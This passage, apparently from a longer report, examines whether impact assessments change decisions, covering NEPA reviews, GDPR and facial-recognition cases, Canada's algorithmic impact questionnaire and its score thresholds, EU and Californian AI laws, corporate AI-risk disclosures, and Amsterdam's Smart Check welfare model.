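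The comparison has other limits. Ruple and colleagues measured time from the publication of the government's proposal, so they excluded any time it had already spent on the review. They also counted each species as a separate rule, and one announcement covered 135 Hawaiian species, so the 571 rules represent far fewer independent decisions. The reviews concerned plans to protect wildlife, and all but one were the shorter kind. By 1983 the Fish and Wildlife Service had written more than 130 such assessments of decisions about species, and all of them had concluded that there would be no significant impact. The comparison is good evidence that not every review causes delay, but it reveals little about reviews of projects such as motorways or dams.

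### Delay and lawsuits

Full statements do take years. The White House Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) gives a median of 2.2 years for those finished in 2024, 28% less than in 2020. The Regulatory Transparency Project, a programme of the conservative Federalist Society, argues that a project needing a full statement commonly loses five years or more, partly because judges halt projects until the agency has written a better statement. The Center for Progressive Reform, a left-leaning advocacy group, replies that reviews are rarely the main cause of delay.

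They partly measure different things. The official figure runs from the day an agency announces a statement to the day it publishes the final version, so it leaves out earlier preparation and later lawsuits. It also doesn't show whether the agency could have used the time for something else. A developer who is still raising money during those two years may lose little, but one who has already raised it pays interest.

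How common NEPA lawsuits seem depends on which decisions are counted. Ruple and Race (2020), in *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*, reviewed 1,499 court opinions and found that opponents challenged only one in 450 NEPA decisions. Agencies make about 50,000 such decisions a year, according to Ruple, Pleune and Heiny, in *Evidence-Based Recommendations for Improving National Environmental Policy Act Implementation*, which would mean about 111 challenges a year. But only about 1% of the decisions, or 500 a year, involve a full environmental impact statement. If every challenge concerned one of those, opponents would be challenging about 22% of them. The true share must be lower, because people also sue over shorter reviews, but the developer of a large project probably faces a much higher risk than one in 450.

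Nobody can compare the total cost of NEPA analyses with their total benefit. The GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that government-wide data on most of these analyses were not readily available. The benefits are even harder to add up, because they are mostly damage that didn't happen.

Congress has nevertheless decided that the process takes too long. On December 3, 2026, President Trump signed a law that limits the scope and length of NEPA reviews and lawsuits over permits, as Geman (2026) reports in *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*. The law had support from both parties, the fossil fuel and renewable energy industries, and many unions. Democratic leaders in the House said it "guts" NEPA, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026).

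### Privacy assessments

Privacy law borrowed the idea of assessing impacts in advance but left out much of the public procedure. Under the GDPR, an organisation must complete a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk for people. The organisation describes what it plans to do, explains why this is necessary and proportionate, and lists the risks and the measures against them. This duty is separate from the one in Article 25.

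The organisation that wants to use the data writes the assessment, with advice from its data protection officer if it has one. It has to ask the people affected for their views only "where appropriate". If a high risk remains despite its precautions, it must consult the regulator before starting. It doesn't have to publish anything, so researchers can't draw a fair sample of these assessments as they can with American impact statements. The ones that become public aren't typical, because they tend to come from disputes or from organisations that are proud of them.

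Some organisations start projects without an impact assessment. In May 2020, England launched Test and Trace, a programme that collected details of the contacts of people with Covid-19. In July, after campaigners threatened to sue, the government admitted that it had not completed the required assessment. It had good reason to hurry, but a later assessment couldn't affect what contact tracers had already collected.

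American agencies have also produced assessments late. A 2002 law requires them to assess privacy before they buy or develop technology that collects information about identifiable people. An FBI unit began searching collections of photographs with facial recognition in 2011, but its assessment did not appear until 2015. Congress's auditors criticised the delay in 2016.

It is also harder to sue over a missing privacy assessment than over a missing environmental one. In 2019 a federal appeals court in Washington rejected a case brought by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which objected that the government had decided to ask about citizenship in the census before completing its privacy assessments. The judges ruled that the group had not shown the kind of injury required to sue, so they didn't have to decide whether the assessments were late.

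An assessment can be influential without a court if a powerful customer commissions it. In 2018 the Dutch justice ministry published one on Microsoft Office, which around 300,000 government employees used. It found that the software sent Microsoft detailed records of how individuals used it, without clearly telling them. The ministry negotiated, and by mid-2019 Microsoft had changed its contract and given administrators more control over what the software sent. Because people were already using the product, the assessment helped correct the problem rather than prevent it.

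### Facial recognition in South Wales

The best-known court case about a data protection impact assessment concerns one written by South Wales Police. From 2017 the force put cameras in public places and compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of, typically, several hundred people. If a face matched no one on the list, the system deleted the data almost immediately. Ed Bridges, who lived in Cardiff, believed the cameras had scanned him while he was shopping and again at a protest outside an arms fair, and he took the force to court.

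Bridges lost in 2019, and the judges accepted the assessment. The Court of Appeal disagreed in August 2020, holding that the rules left officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. It also found that the force had assumed in its assessment that it was respecting people's right to privacy, and so had not properly examined the risk that it wasn't or how to address that risk.

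The court also found that the police had never done enough to check whether the software made more mistakes with women or with people from ethnic minorities. The manufacturer had, for commercial reasons, refused to reveal its training data. There was no clear evidence that the software was biased, but the judges said the force had a duty to find out whether it was.

The National Physical Laboratory later tested the software for South Wales Police and London's police. It found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups when the system required a fairly close match. With a looser setting, the system wrongly matched Black people more often. Officers could therefore choose a setting that avoided a known harm, which they could not have done using the original assessment.

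That is a changed decision, the second of the three levels of effect, but Bridges and the judges deserve most of the credit. The assessment helped indirectly, by putting the force's reasoning on paper, where a court could examine it. The case also took more than two years, during which the cameras continued to scan people.

### Conditions for influence

These records suggest that an assessment has more influence if it comes early, outsiders can read it, somebody can challenge it, and somebody checks the results. The evidence for these conditions is uneven, and none of it is experimental.

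The evidence for starting assessments early is mainly professional opinion. *The Effect of NEPA Outside the Courtroom* argues that developers who start early may find problems while they can still redesign or move a project. The late assessments in England and at the FBI fit this view, but they are individual cases. A proper test would compare similar projects whose assessments began at different times.

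Publication has somewhat better support, because Stava and colleagues linked particular changes to public comments. But every statement they studied had a public draft, so they couldn't see what agencies would have changed without one. CATF's *Rolling back NEPA puts clean energy progress and public trust at risk* (2025) reports that recent rules no longer require three federal departments to publish drafts for comment, a change that CATF, an environmental group, opposes. If some of the departments' offices keep publishing drafts and others stop, researchers could compare how often each group changes its plans. Offices that choose to publish may be more open to change anyway, so comparing one office before and after it suddenly stops publishing would be more informative.

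The threat of a lawsuit is harder to study because agencies write every statement knowing that someone might sue. Bridges changed what one police force had to check, but nobody knows how many other forces improved their assessments as a result. The new American limits on lawsuits could also help researchers study this threat, but the same law shortens the reviews, so the two effects would be hard to separate.

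Specialists such as Bond et al. (2024) support follow-up. They propose making assessments much leaner and charging developers to help pay for managing the impacts that actually occur. The audits give a practical reason for follow-up, because without measurements after construction nobody would have known how wrong the Australian predictions were.

Follow-up also requires a prediction specific enough to be proved wrong. No later figure could disprove a statement by the invented city that its model "may affect some groups more than others". If the city instead predicts that the model will wrongly select no more than 4% of immigrant applicants a year, an official can count the mistakes. With 3,000 immigrant applicants in a year, more than 120 mistakes would show that the city had been too optimistic.

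## Laws that require AI systems to be assessed in advance

The invented city has so far examined its fraud model voluntarily, but since April 2020 Canadian federal departments have had to complete an assessment before using a new automated system to help make decisions about people. The European Union and California have passed laws that impose similar duties, but the main duties don't start to apply until 2027. Canada is therefore the best place to look for results, although most of them are counts of documents.

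### Canada's questionnaire

The Canadian rules come from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that oversees federal administration. They cover systems that assist an official's judgement as well as those that replace it, so they apply to a system that shows an investigator a risk score. A city doesn't have to follow them, but anyone may use the questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment.

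In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a department answers 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, and receives points for its answers. The table shows the six areas of risk, with invented scores for the city.

| Area of risk | Questions | Maximum points | Invented city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project: why the department wants automation, and whom it serves | 10 | 22 | 14 |
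| System: what it does and who developed it | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm: whether anyone can explain its output | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision: what kind of decision it supports | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Impact: effects on rights, health and income, and how long they last | 20 | 52 | 28 |
| Data: how sensitive and how reliable the data are | 16 | 55 | 32 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 95 |

The city's raw score is 95 out of 169, or 56%. Level I covers scores up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75%, and Level IV anything higher. The fraud model is therefore at Level III, which means "high impact".

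A department deducts 15% from its raw score if it earns at least 80% of the 77 points for mitigation, and nothing otherwise. Since 80% of 77 is 61.6, the city needs 62 points. If it has 61, it can qualify for the deduction by earning one more point for planning a better record of how investigators reach their decisions.

| | 61 points for mitigation | 62 points for mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the maximum | 79.2% | 80.5% |
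| Deduction from the raw score | None | 14.25 |
| Final score | 95 | 80.75 |
| Final score as a share of 169 | 56.2% | 47.8% |
| Level | III | II |

One extra point has moved the model down a level. The deduction also moves any project with a raw score between 51% and about 59% down a level, and any project between 76% and about 88% from Level IV to Level III.

The level determines what the department must do next. The duties below come from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft. The government amended the rules in June 2025, so the final wording may differ in places.

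| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review by qualified experts | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Study of effects on different groups of people | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation | General, on a website | Also a personal one for anyone refused a benefit | As Level II | As Level II |
| Final decision | The system may make it | The system may make it | A human must make it | A human must make it |
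| Who approves the system | A senior official | A senior official | The head of the department | The Treasury Board |

The drop from Level III to Level II could matter a great deal to an applicant. At Level III an official has to make the final decision about a benefit, but at Level II the city could let software make it, as long as staff check the system's quality and can override it. The city earned its extra point by planning better records, which are useful but don't replace an official who reads the file.

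At every level, departments have to test a system for bias before launch, monitor its results and tell people how they can challenge a decision. In the draft, the government also proposed that departments record complaints and the occasions when staff override the system, and use these records to correct problems.

### Incentives in the score

The deduction gives departments a reason to add safeguards only when their mitigation score is near the threshold. Raising that score from 30 to 50 would not change a department's final score. Departments can also make up for points missed on one safeguard with points from others. Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 points, so the city could reach the threshold of 62 without consulting anyone, including welfare applicants.

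Missing information is a bigger problem because it can lower the risk score. The Secretariat tells departments that don't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. Suppose 12 of the city's 95 points come from questions about the supplier's algorithm and training data, and the supplier hasn't answered them yet. Without those points, the city scores 83, or 49%, which is Level II without any deduction.

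The weights are also debatable, because data can add more points than impact. A system with the worst possible answers in the other five areas but no points for data would score 114 out of 169, or 67%, and couldn't reach Level IV however severe its effects on people. This is an extreme case, since real systems will nearly always score some points for data, but it shows how much the level depends on the weights.

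### Completion, timing and quality

A department should fill in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, then publish the final version. The second time, the team should correct any answers it didn't know at first. But by then the city may have signed contracts and hired staff on the assumption that its model is at Level II.

Some departments do assess systems early. PSPC, the department that handles federal pay, did so for a prototype AI assistant for a backlog of pay cases. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* rated the project Level II while it was still in the design phase.

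Canadian government departments used to publish their assessments less promptly, or at least under less clear rules. The Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* listed the timing of publication among the problems with the rules. In April 2023 the government responded by requiring departments to publish both the assessment and the experts' findings before launching a system, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes.

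Few assessments have been published. Western News (2024) reported 18 in April 2024, five years after the rules took effect, and the World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, reported 22 that August. Nearly half were about immigration systems, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*.

It is hard to tell how many assessments there should have been without a list of the systems that fall under the rules. In November 2025 Canada published a register of 409 federal AI systems, which Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed in *Bureaucratic Silences*. The 22 assessments equal about 5% of that total, but this is not a fair completion rate, because 86% of the systems in the register are for internal use, many of them probably make no decisions about individuals, and the two counts are 15 months apart.

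IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), the immigration department's reply to a question in Parliament, reports that the department had published more assessments than any other and had received a perfect score for following the rules. This is evidence of diligence, but it doesn't show whether the assessments improved how the department treated visa applicants.

There is less evidence about the quality of these assessments, and it is less favorable. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examines a completed assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews and finds little discussion of why the tool might do harm. The assessment opens with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stakes are very high, and leaves no room to explain the answers. An engineer who learns only that the stakes are high can't tell what to change. The Canadian government has since added more detailed questions and more space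 for explanations, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Finding out whether departments use that space well would require reading the newer assessments.

The people who fill in the form may matter as much as its wording. Canadian officials told the World Privacy Forum that mixed teams produce better assessments than IT staff working alone. This is their impression, not a measurement, but it fits the earlier evidence that two teams using the same method find different failures.

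The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a case close to the invented city's, a machine-learning system for employment insurance work. The system scored 30 points, which placed it at Level I, so no outside expert had to review it. That may well be the right level, but the rules make a wrong one hard to detect. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) lists checking the department's answers and confirming the level as the reviewer's first task. Reviews start only at Level II, so a project wrongly scored at Level I doesn't get this check.

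None of these sources reports how often a Canadian assessment led a department to change or abandon a system, or whether fewer people were harmed as a result. Departments must publish information on how well each system meets its programme's goals. But the goal in the invented city is to find errors in applications, and the model could do this well while still leading the city to send investigators to hundreds of honest households.

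### The EU's two duties

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, and a high-risk category that includes some systems used to give people access to essential public services. The city's fraud model would probably be high-risk, because a public authority would use it to help decide who keeps a benefit. The model's supplier and the city would then have separate duties.

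Article 9 of the Act requires the supplier to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate how serious they are, and take measures against them. The supplier must keep doing this for as long as the system is in use, taking account of what it learns after release. It follows much the same order as in safety engineering, first designing risks out where this is technically feasible, then adding controls for the rest, and then informing and training users. It must also test the system before selling it, against metrics and thresholds it has set in advance.

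This closes part of the gap left by Article 25 of the GDPR, because the company that builds the system has to do the upfront analysis itself. The analysis has to include reasonably foreseeable misuse, which means use outside the system's intended purpose that could result from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, a supplier may tell investigators in the manual to treat the score as advice, but an investigator with 40 files to finish by Friday may open an investigation into everyone with a high score without reading the files. The supplier can expect this, so a warning in the manual isn't enough if a change to the software could prevent it. The software could hide the score until the investigator has recorded a first impression of the file.

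Other cases are harder to classify. The supplier should probably expect another department to ask for the scores, since officials often reuse data. It is less clear whether the supplier should expect an employee to sell the list of selected families to a moneylender. Published incidents can help settle such arguments, because it is hard to call a misuse unforeseeable once it has happened in another city.

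Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies, such as city governments, to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use certain high-risk AI systems. The same duty applies to some private organisations, such as banks that use AI to score borrowers. The organisation must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often. It must also list the groups likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, the arrangements for human oversight and what it will do if the risks materialise (*AI Impact Assessments*, 2026). It must then notify the regulator of the results.

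The hypothetical city already has most of this material from its upfront analysis, including the risk to immigrant applicants and the error rate at which it will switch the model off.

The duty comes late, though, because it applies before the system's first use, and by then the city may have paid for the system. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, argues that an organisation must always be able to stop or refuse a system that crosses a red line. CECU also wants people to be able to challenge the results of an assessment, and it wants public participation to be funded. A city could follow this advice by making its contract with the supplier conditional on the assessment.

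These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them in an amending law known as the AI Omnibus. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems such as the fraud model, and from August 2, 2028 to AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. Nobody has yet had to write an Article 27 assessment, so there are no results to examine.

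Organisations that want to practise assessing their AI systems can use ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025. It gives guidance on when and how to assess an AI system's effects on individuals and society, and on how to document the assessment. The standard is voluntary, and following it doesn't by itself prove compliance with the EU AI Act.

### Companion chatbots in California

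California's Senate Bill 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, has a much narrower target. It is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025. His parents are suing OpenAI over its chatbot's role in his death, and the company disputes liability.

Brinsa (2026) explains in *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable* that a company's main duty, from July 1, 2027, is to assess and document the risks to children before it offers a new or substantially modified companion chatbot in California. It must consider physical, financial, psychological and emotional harm, as well as privacy and discrimination. It must also record the research and benchmarks it used and what it did about the risks it found.

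The law covers systems that respond in an adaptive, human-like way and can sustain a relationship over several conversations, even if they weren't made for children. A general-purpose assistant may therefore qualify. Tools for customer service, work and technical help are exempt.

California also prescribes some of the design. For children, notifications and long-term memory are normally off, a single session generally ends after an hour, and the daily limit is two hours. These are protective defaults like those in privacy by design, and they apply whatever the company concludes in its assessment. That seems sensible for a harm lawmakers already know about, though the assessment is more useful for harms they haven't thought of.

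Whether an update requires a new assessment will depend on what counts as a substantial modification. Brinsa mentions a new model, a better memory and an adjustment that makes the chatbot warmer as changes that could require one. Suppose a company releases ten updates, each of which makes teenagers' conversations 3% longer. No single update looks substantial, but together they make conversations about 34% longer (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34). The company could avoid this by comparing each version with the last one it assessed instead of with the previous update.

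An assessment before release also has to predict harm that develops slowly. A teenager may become dependent on a chatbot over hundreds of conversations, none of which would look alarming alone. Testers can simulate long relationships, but they can't observe a real 14-year-old for a year before launch. The company therefore needs to keep checking after release to find out whether its predictions were right.

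Brinsa expects the documents to be used in lawsuits, because a family could argue that the company foresaw a danger and ignored it. This gives companies a good reason to act on what they find, but it could also tempt their lawyers to keep the list of dangers short. Courts could reduce that temptation by treating an obvious harm missing from the list as seriously as one the company listed and ignored.

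### Frontier models: publishing plans or asking permission

Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required large developers of the most capable models, often called frontier models, to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments for it.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that AI changes so quickly that lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. California therefore lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence that government bodies can check. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and applies to large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million (The Paypers, *New York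 RAISE Act*, November 2026). Fines for a first violation reach $1 million, which is only 0.2% of $500 million, so bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent.

Under these laws, companies still decide how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI, for example, applied its own standards when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Several proposals from late 2026 would give the government a say in that decision, including three described by Transformer in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) and one by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026).

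| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Main duty for developers | Could the government stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force | Publish a safety framework and risk summaries | No |
| RAISE Act, New York | Applies from January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed in Congress | Undergo evaluations, but without binding federal safety standards | Yes |
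| MONITOR Act | Proposed in Congress | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Accept government evaluators inside the company | Yes, and it could require limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| Amodei's outline | Proposal by a company leader | Assess risks and allow outside testing | Yes, including risky training |

Amodei's proposal to let the government block risky training comes closest to responsible AI by design, because officials could intervene before the model exists. But they would have the least evidence then, and would have to judge a forecast of the model's abilities, which developers can't reliably make from smaller models. Officials could still check facts that don't depend on a forecast: how the previous model did in tests, how well the company protects its models from theft, and which results would make the company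 stop.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The worry is that established companies will support rules they can afford to follow and their smaller competitors can't. A revenue threshold like New York's partly addresses this by exempting small developers, but it doesn't address the suspicion that a large company will help write rules that suit its own products.

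### Paperwork, delay and self-assessment

Opponents of compulsory assessments complain about paperwork, and Canada's questionnaire has grown. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* described an early version with about 60 questions. A later edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 85, and the current one has 106.

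Filling in the form isn't a great burden. The Government of Canada estimated that answering the 80 or so questions in an online version of its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* would take at least 35 minutes, though collecting the supporting documents takes much longer. A department that finished in 35 minutes would have spent about 26 seconds on each question, and that lack of thought would be a bigger concern than red tape. The form has grown partly because critics found the early assessments too thin, so the government can't easily satisfy both those critics and people who find the form burdensome.

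Delay is a more serious objection for products that change often. The Canadian guide suggests allowing one to three months for an expert review. That is a short wait for a welfare system that a city will use for ten years, but a chatbot that is updated every month could be under review all the time unless only major changes required a review.

In 2024 Colorado adopted an AI law that required impact assessments, but in May 2026 it replaced the law and dropped this requirement, according to Aona AI's *AI Impact Assessment Template*. The repeal shows that the requirement had lost political support. The original law had not yet taken effect, so the repeal can't show whether the assessments would have worked.

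The hardest objection to answer is that organizations assess their own systems. The department or company that fills in the form usually wants the project to go ahead, and it can choose answers that lead to a lower risk level. In Canada, the department also selects its own expert reviewers, though it must check them for conflicts of interest.

Supporters can reply that the people who build a system know it best, and that publication lets others check their work. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute mentions an immigration lawyer who uses the published Canadian assessments to understand systems that affect clients. The assessments help because the lawyer has a decision to contest and knows something about how the government reached it. Similarly, in the South Wales facial recognition case, an outsider was able to challenge an imperfect assessment.

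Das and colleagues are less hopeful about disclosure. They found that Canada's AI register gives technical descriptions of systems but leaves out much about the staff who use them, how those staff are trained and how they deal with uncertain results. A welfare applicant who reads that a system is "reliable", for example, can't tell whether an investigator is allowed to ignore its score. They warn that such documents may become "a performative compliance exercise". They studied the register, not the assessments, although officials compiled the register partly from assessments.

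Researchers could use Canada's 80% threshold for mitigation points to test whether the stricter duties at higher impact levels help. A project with 61 points and a similar one with 62 may have almost the same safeguards but end up at different levels. If projects just below the threshold later made fewer wrong decisions, their stricter duties would be a likely reason. The test would need hundreds of assessments, and Canada had published only 22 by August 2024. Departments can also add an easy measure to reach 62 points, so projects on either side of the threshold may differ in how keen their managers were to avoid the duties.

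The EU's duties for systems like the fraud model don't begin until December 2027, so public bodies could spend the year before then recording how often they wrongly investigate or refuse people. The invented city could start by counting the honest applicants its caseworkers now select for investigation. Amsterdam had no such count to compare with its pilot, and the invented city won't have one either if it starts counting only after the model has replaced the caseworkers' choices.

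## Foreseen harms compared with what happened

If the invented city counts its caseworkers' mistakes for a year, it can later compare what it expected of the fraud model with what the model did. Few organisations keep such records, so researchers rely on public databases of AI incidents and on a few projects whose internal decisions have become known.

### 1,901 incidents and the warnings before them

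Companies that sell shares in the United States must disclose, in regular filings, the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, checked whether companies had warned of a kind of AI harm before it happened. They collected 9,001 incidents from three databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had made filings both before and after the incident.

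A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, assigned each incident one of 24 risk types, such as discrimination or lack of robustness, and did the same for passages about AI in the filings. Its labels closely matched a human coder's on a sample of 100 incidents (a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement). An incident counted as disclosed if its risk type appeared in a company's filing.

| | Disclosed after the incident | Not disclosed after it |
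|---|---|---|
| Disclosed before the incident | 845 (44.5%) | 7 (0.4%) |
| Not disclosed before it | 99 (5.2%) | 950 (50.0%) |

Even a very general warning was enough for an incident to count as disclosed. In August 2018, Microsoft told investors that "AI algorithms may be flawed" and that datasets might contain biased information. This covered an incident that November, when a researcher reported that Microsoft's software read more negative emotions in the faces of Black basketball players than in those of white ones. A month later, a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Amazon's annual reports before and after the accident mentioned no harm from AI.

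To check the matches, Allmendinger and colleagues used two language models to review the filings for 94 of the 845 incidents that counted as disclosed both before and after. One model classified 46 of the warnings as describing the harm for the same kind of system or use, 43 as general, and 5 as not fitting. If the same proportions hold for all 845, companies had given specific warnings ahead of roughly 413 of the 1,901 incidents (22%).

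Companies were much more likely to disclose some harms than others. They never disclosed the risk type of 33% of system failures, such as a car that crashes or a chatbot that invents facts, compared with 98% of harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation or damage to the news media. In one of these societal cases, changes to Google's search algorithms cut the traffic of independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Differences between companies and years explain only part of the gap. If disclosure had depended on those alone, companies would have disclosed the risk type beforehand for 54% of system failures and 29% of harms to society, rather than the actual 62% and 1%.

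A likely reason is that a crash leads to lawsuits and recalls, while a newspaper that loses readers can rarely make Google pay. But a filing is a poor record of what designers foresaw. It would look the same whether a team predicted the damage to newspapers and the company decided it didn't matter to investors, or the harm was "willfully unforeseen", in the phrase of Bliss and colleagues.

A warning doesn't prove that a company analysed the risk, because its lawyers can write one without talking to its engineers. Of the 972 times a company began to disclose a new type of risk, 94% were in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT. Only 6% came within a year after an incident of that type at the same company. Most companies seem to have reacted to the general discussion of AI rather than to their own failures.

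Companies also said little about those failures afterwards. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led a company to revise its warning to mention the technology, product or harm involved, and companies themselves reported 33 of the incidents.

### Intended use and misuse

Allmendinger and colleagues also coded whether each harm came from the use the provider intended or from misuse, but they don't report the totals. The nearest figure is for the risk group "malicious actors and misuse", which accounts for 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901. The share falls partly because nobody had identified the organisation behind the AI system in 1,706 of the incidents in this group. For example, a victim of a cloned voice may never learn which company's software the fraudster used.

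The 43% is only a rough guide to misuse. In April 2026 hackers persuaded Meta's AI support assistant to hand over other people's Instagram accounts, which is clearly misuse but counts as a security vulnerability. A government that buys a mass surveillance system and uses it exactly as the maker intended falls into the malicious group, even though this isn't misuse. Even so, a team that considers only the intended use of its product will probably miss a large share of what goes wrong.

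### Ranking past incidents for a planned product

A team with thousands of incident reports still has to find the few that matter for its own product. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, built a system that ranks 2,034 past incidents by their relevance to a product that may not exist yet. A language model, GPT-4o, first describes the product and each incident by eight features. The system then calculates

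score = σ(sum of the weights of matching features + 0.503 × similarity of the texts + a constant),

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The heaviest weights are for the type of technology (1.178) and the area of application (1.058).

Suppose the invented city enters its fraud model. In one past incident, a program with fixed rules wrongly accused unemployed people of fraud. This incident matches the city's model on area of application, type of output and target users, which adds 1.058 + 0.762 + 0.650 = 2.470 to its score. Another incident involves a model that ranks job applicants. It matches on type of technology and class of model, which adds 1.178 + 0.632 = 1.810. If the texts of both incidents are equally similar to the city's entry, the first incident ranks higher, although its software works differently from the city's. The city can then read what happened to the people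 accused.

Tang and colleagues compared the RiskLens ranking with one based only on text similarity, using GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-4o picked the RiskLens suggestion in 212 of 246 comparisons (86%). For a digital wallet, for example, RiskLens suggested an incident in which users of the chatbot service Character AI could see other people's private conversations. The simpler method suggested a dispute over the images Adobe had used to train a model. For products that appeared later, GPT-4o picked the RiskLens suggestion in 128 of 150 comparisons.

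But GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance ratings from which RiskLens learned its weights, so the result partly reflects GPT-4o's consistency with its own ratings. A human rater agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of a sample of 50 comparisons, which gives the result some support, though the rater was one of the paper's authors. More importantly, nobody checked whether the products later caused the harms that RiskLens suggested. Researchers could test this by taking products that later appeared in an incident database, giving RiskLens only the reports from before each launch, and checking whether its top five suggestions resembled what happened.

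Twenty-one people with AI experience also drew up a plan for assessing a product, then used RiskLens and revised it. They rated the revised plan higher on all 11 scales, but there was no comparison group, and people who have just spent an hour improving a plan usually think it is better. One participant gave a more convincing reason for preferring the revised plan, saying that the first judgement had been "just like a gut feeling" and the incident reports gave it support.

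Participants also noted that the eight features omitted factors such as vulnerable groups and existing safeguards. These omissions matter because an incident may not apply to a new product. If the invented city keeps paying benefits during investigations, it can use a report about families who lost their income to understand why that safeguard exists, but not to judge what its own model is likely to do.

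### Prevented harms leave no report

Incident databases can't show how often an upfront analysis works. Suppose 200 teams each plan a product, and 100 of them carry out a careful analysis while the other 100 don't. In each group, 20 designs contain a flaw that would hurt people. The analysis finds 10 of the 20 flaws in the first group.

| | Careful analysis | No analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Products planned | 100 | 100 |
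| Dangerous designs | 20 | 20 |
| Flaws corrected on paper | 10 | 0 |
| Incidents in the database | 10 | 20 |

The analysis has halved the number of incidents. But the database contains 30 reports, and in ten of them a careful team failed to prevent the harm. A reader can't see the benefit from these reports alone, because incident databases don't record how many products each group had planned.

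Allmendinger and colleagues removed events without harm when they screened news reports from one of their three sources. That was reasonable for a study of harm, but it also removed near misses. The AI Incident Database accepts near misses, but somebody has to report them, and a team that corrects a flaw during design has no reason to report it. The project that a doctoral student's supervisor rejected because it could be misused will never appear in any database.

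The number of reports also depends on how carefully people look. Michigan's agency took more than two years to notice that its fraud flags were mostly false, and for most of that time an incident database would have had no record of the problem. A better-run agency that checked its flags every month would have had an incident to report much sooner.

Studying individual cases can fill some of these gaps, because documents and interviews may show who expected what and who had the power to act on those expectations.

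### Smart Check in Amsterdam

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, its model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes who objected to it and when.

In autumn 2021 officials presented the plan to the Participation Council, 15 people who included welfare recipients and their advocates. The officials then dropped some of the variables the council distrusted, such as age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It also called the model disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

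Among the other advisers, the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, did not. He warned that migrant women could still do worse even if the developers equalised the results for migrants as a whole. Elected councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

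The city's entry in the Algorithm Register contains claims made before the pilot ended, so they can be compared with the results Lighthouse Reports later obtained.

| What the city expected | What happened in the pilot |
|---|---|
| The model would treat groups more equally than staff did, on almost all sensitive characteristics. | The model wrongly selected women more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. |
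| It would judge better than staff which applications needed investigation. | It was about as good as staff. |
| It would lead to fewer unnecessary investigations. | The number of investigations mostly rose. |

The city deserves credit for publishing such specific predictions. It had some reason for confidence, since its system had been 20% more accurate than caseworkers in an internal test.

The developers had also made a difficult choice about what "fair" meant. The table shows the original model's results per 1,000 applicants in each group, calculated from percentages that Lighthouse Reports published.

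| Original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Selected for investigation | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly selected | 137 | 177 |
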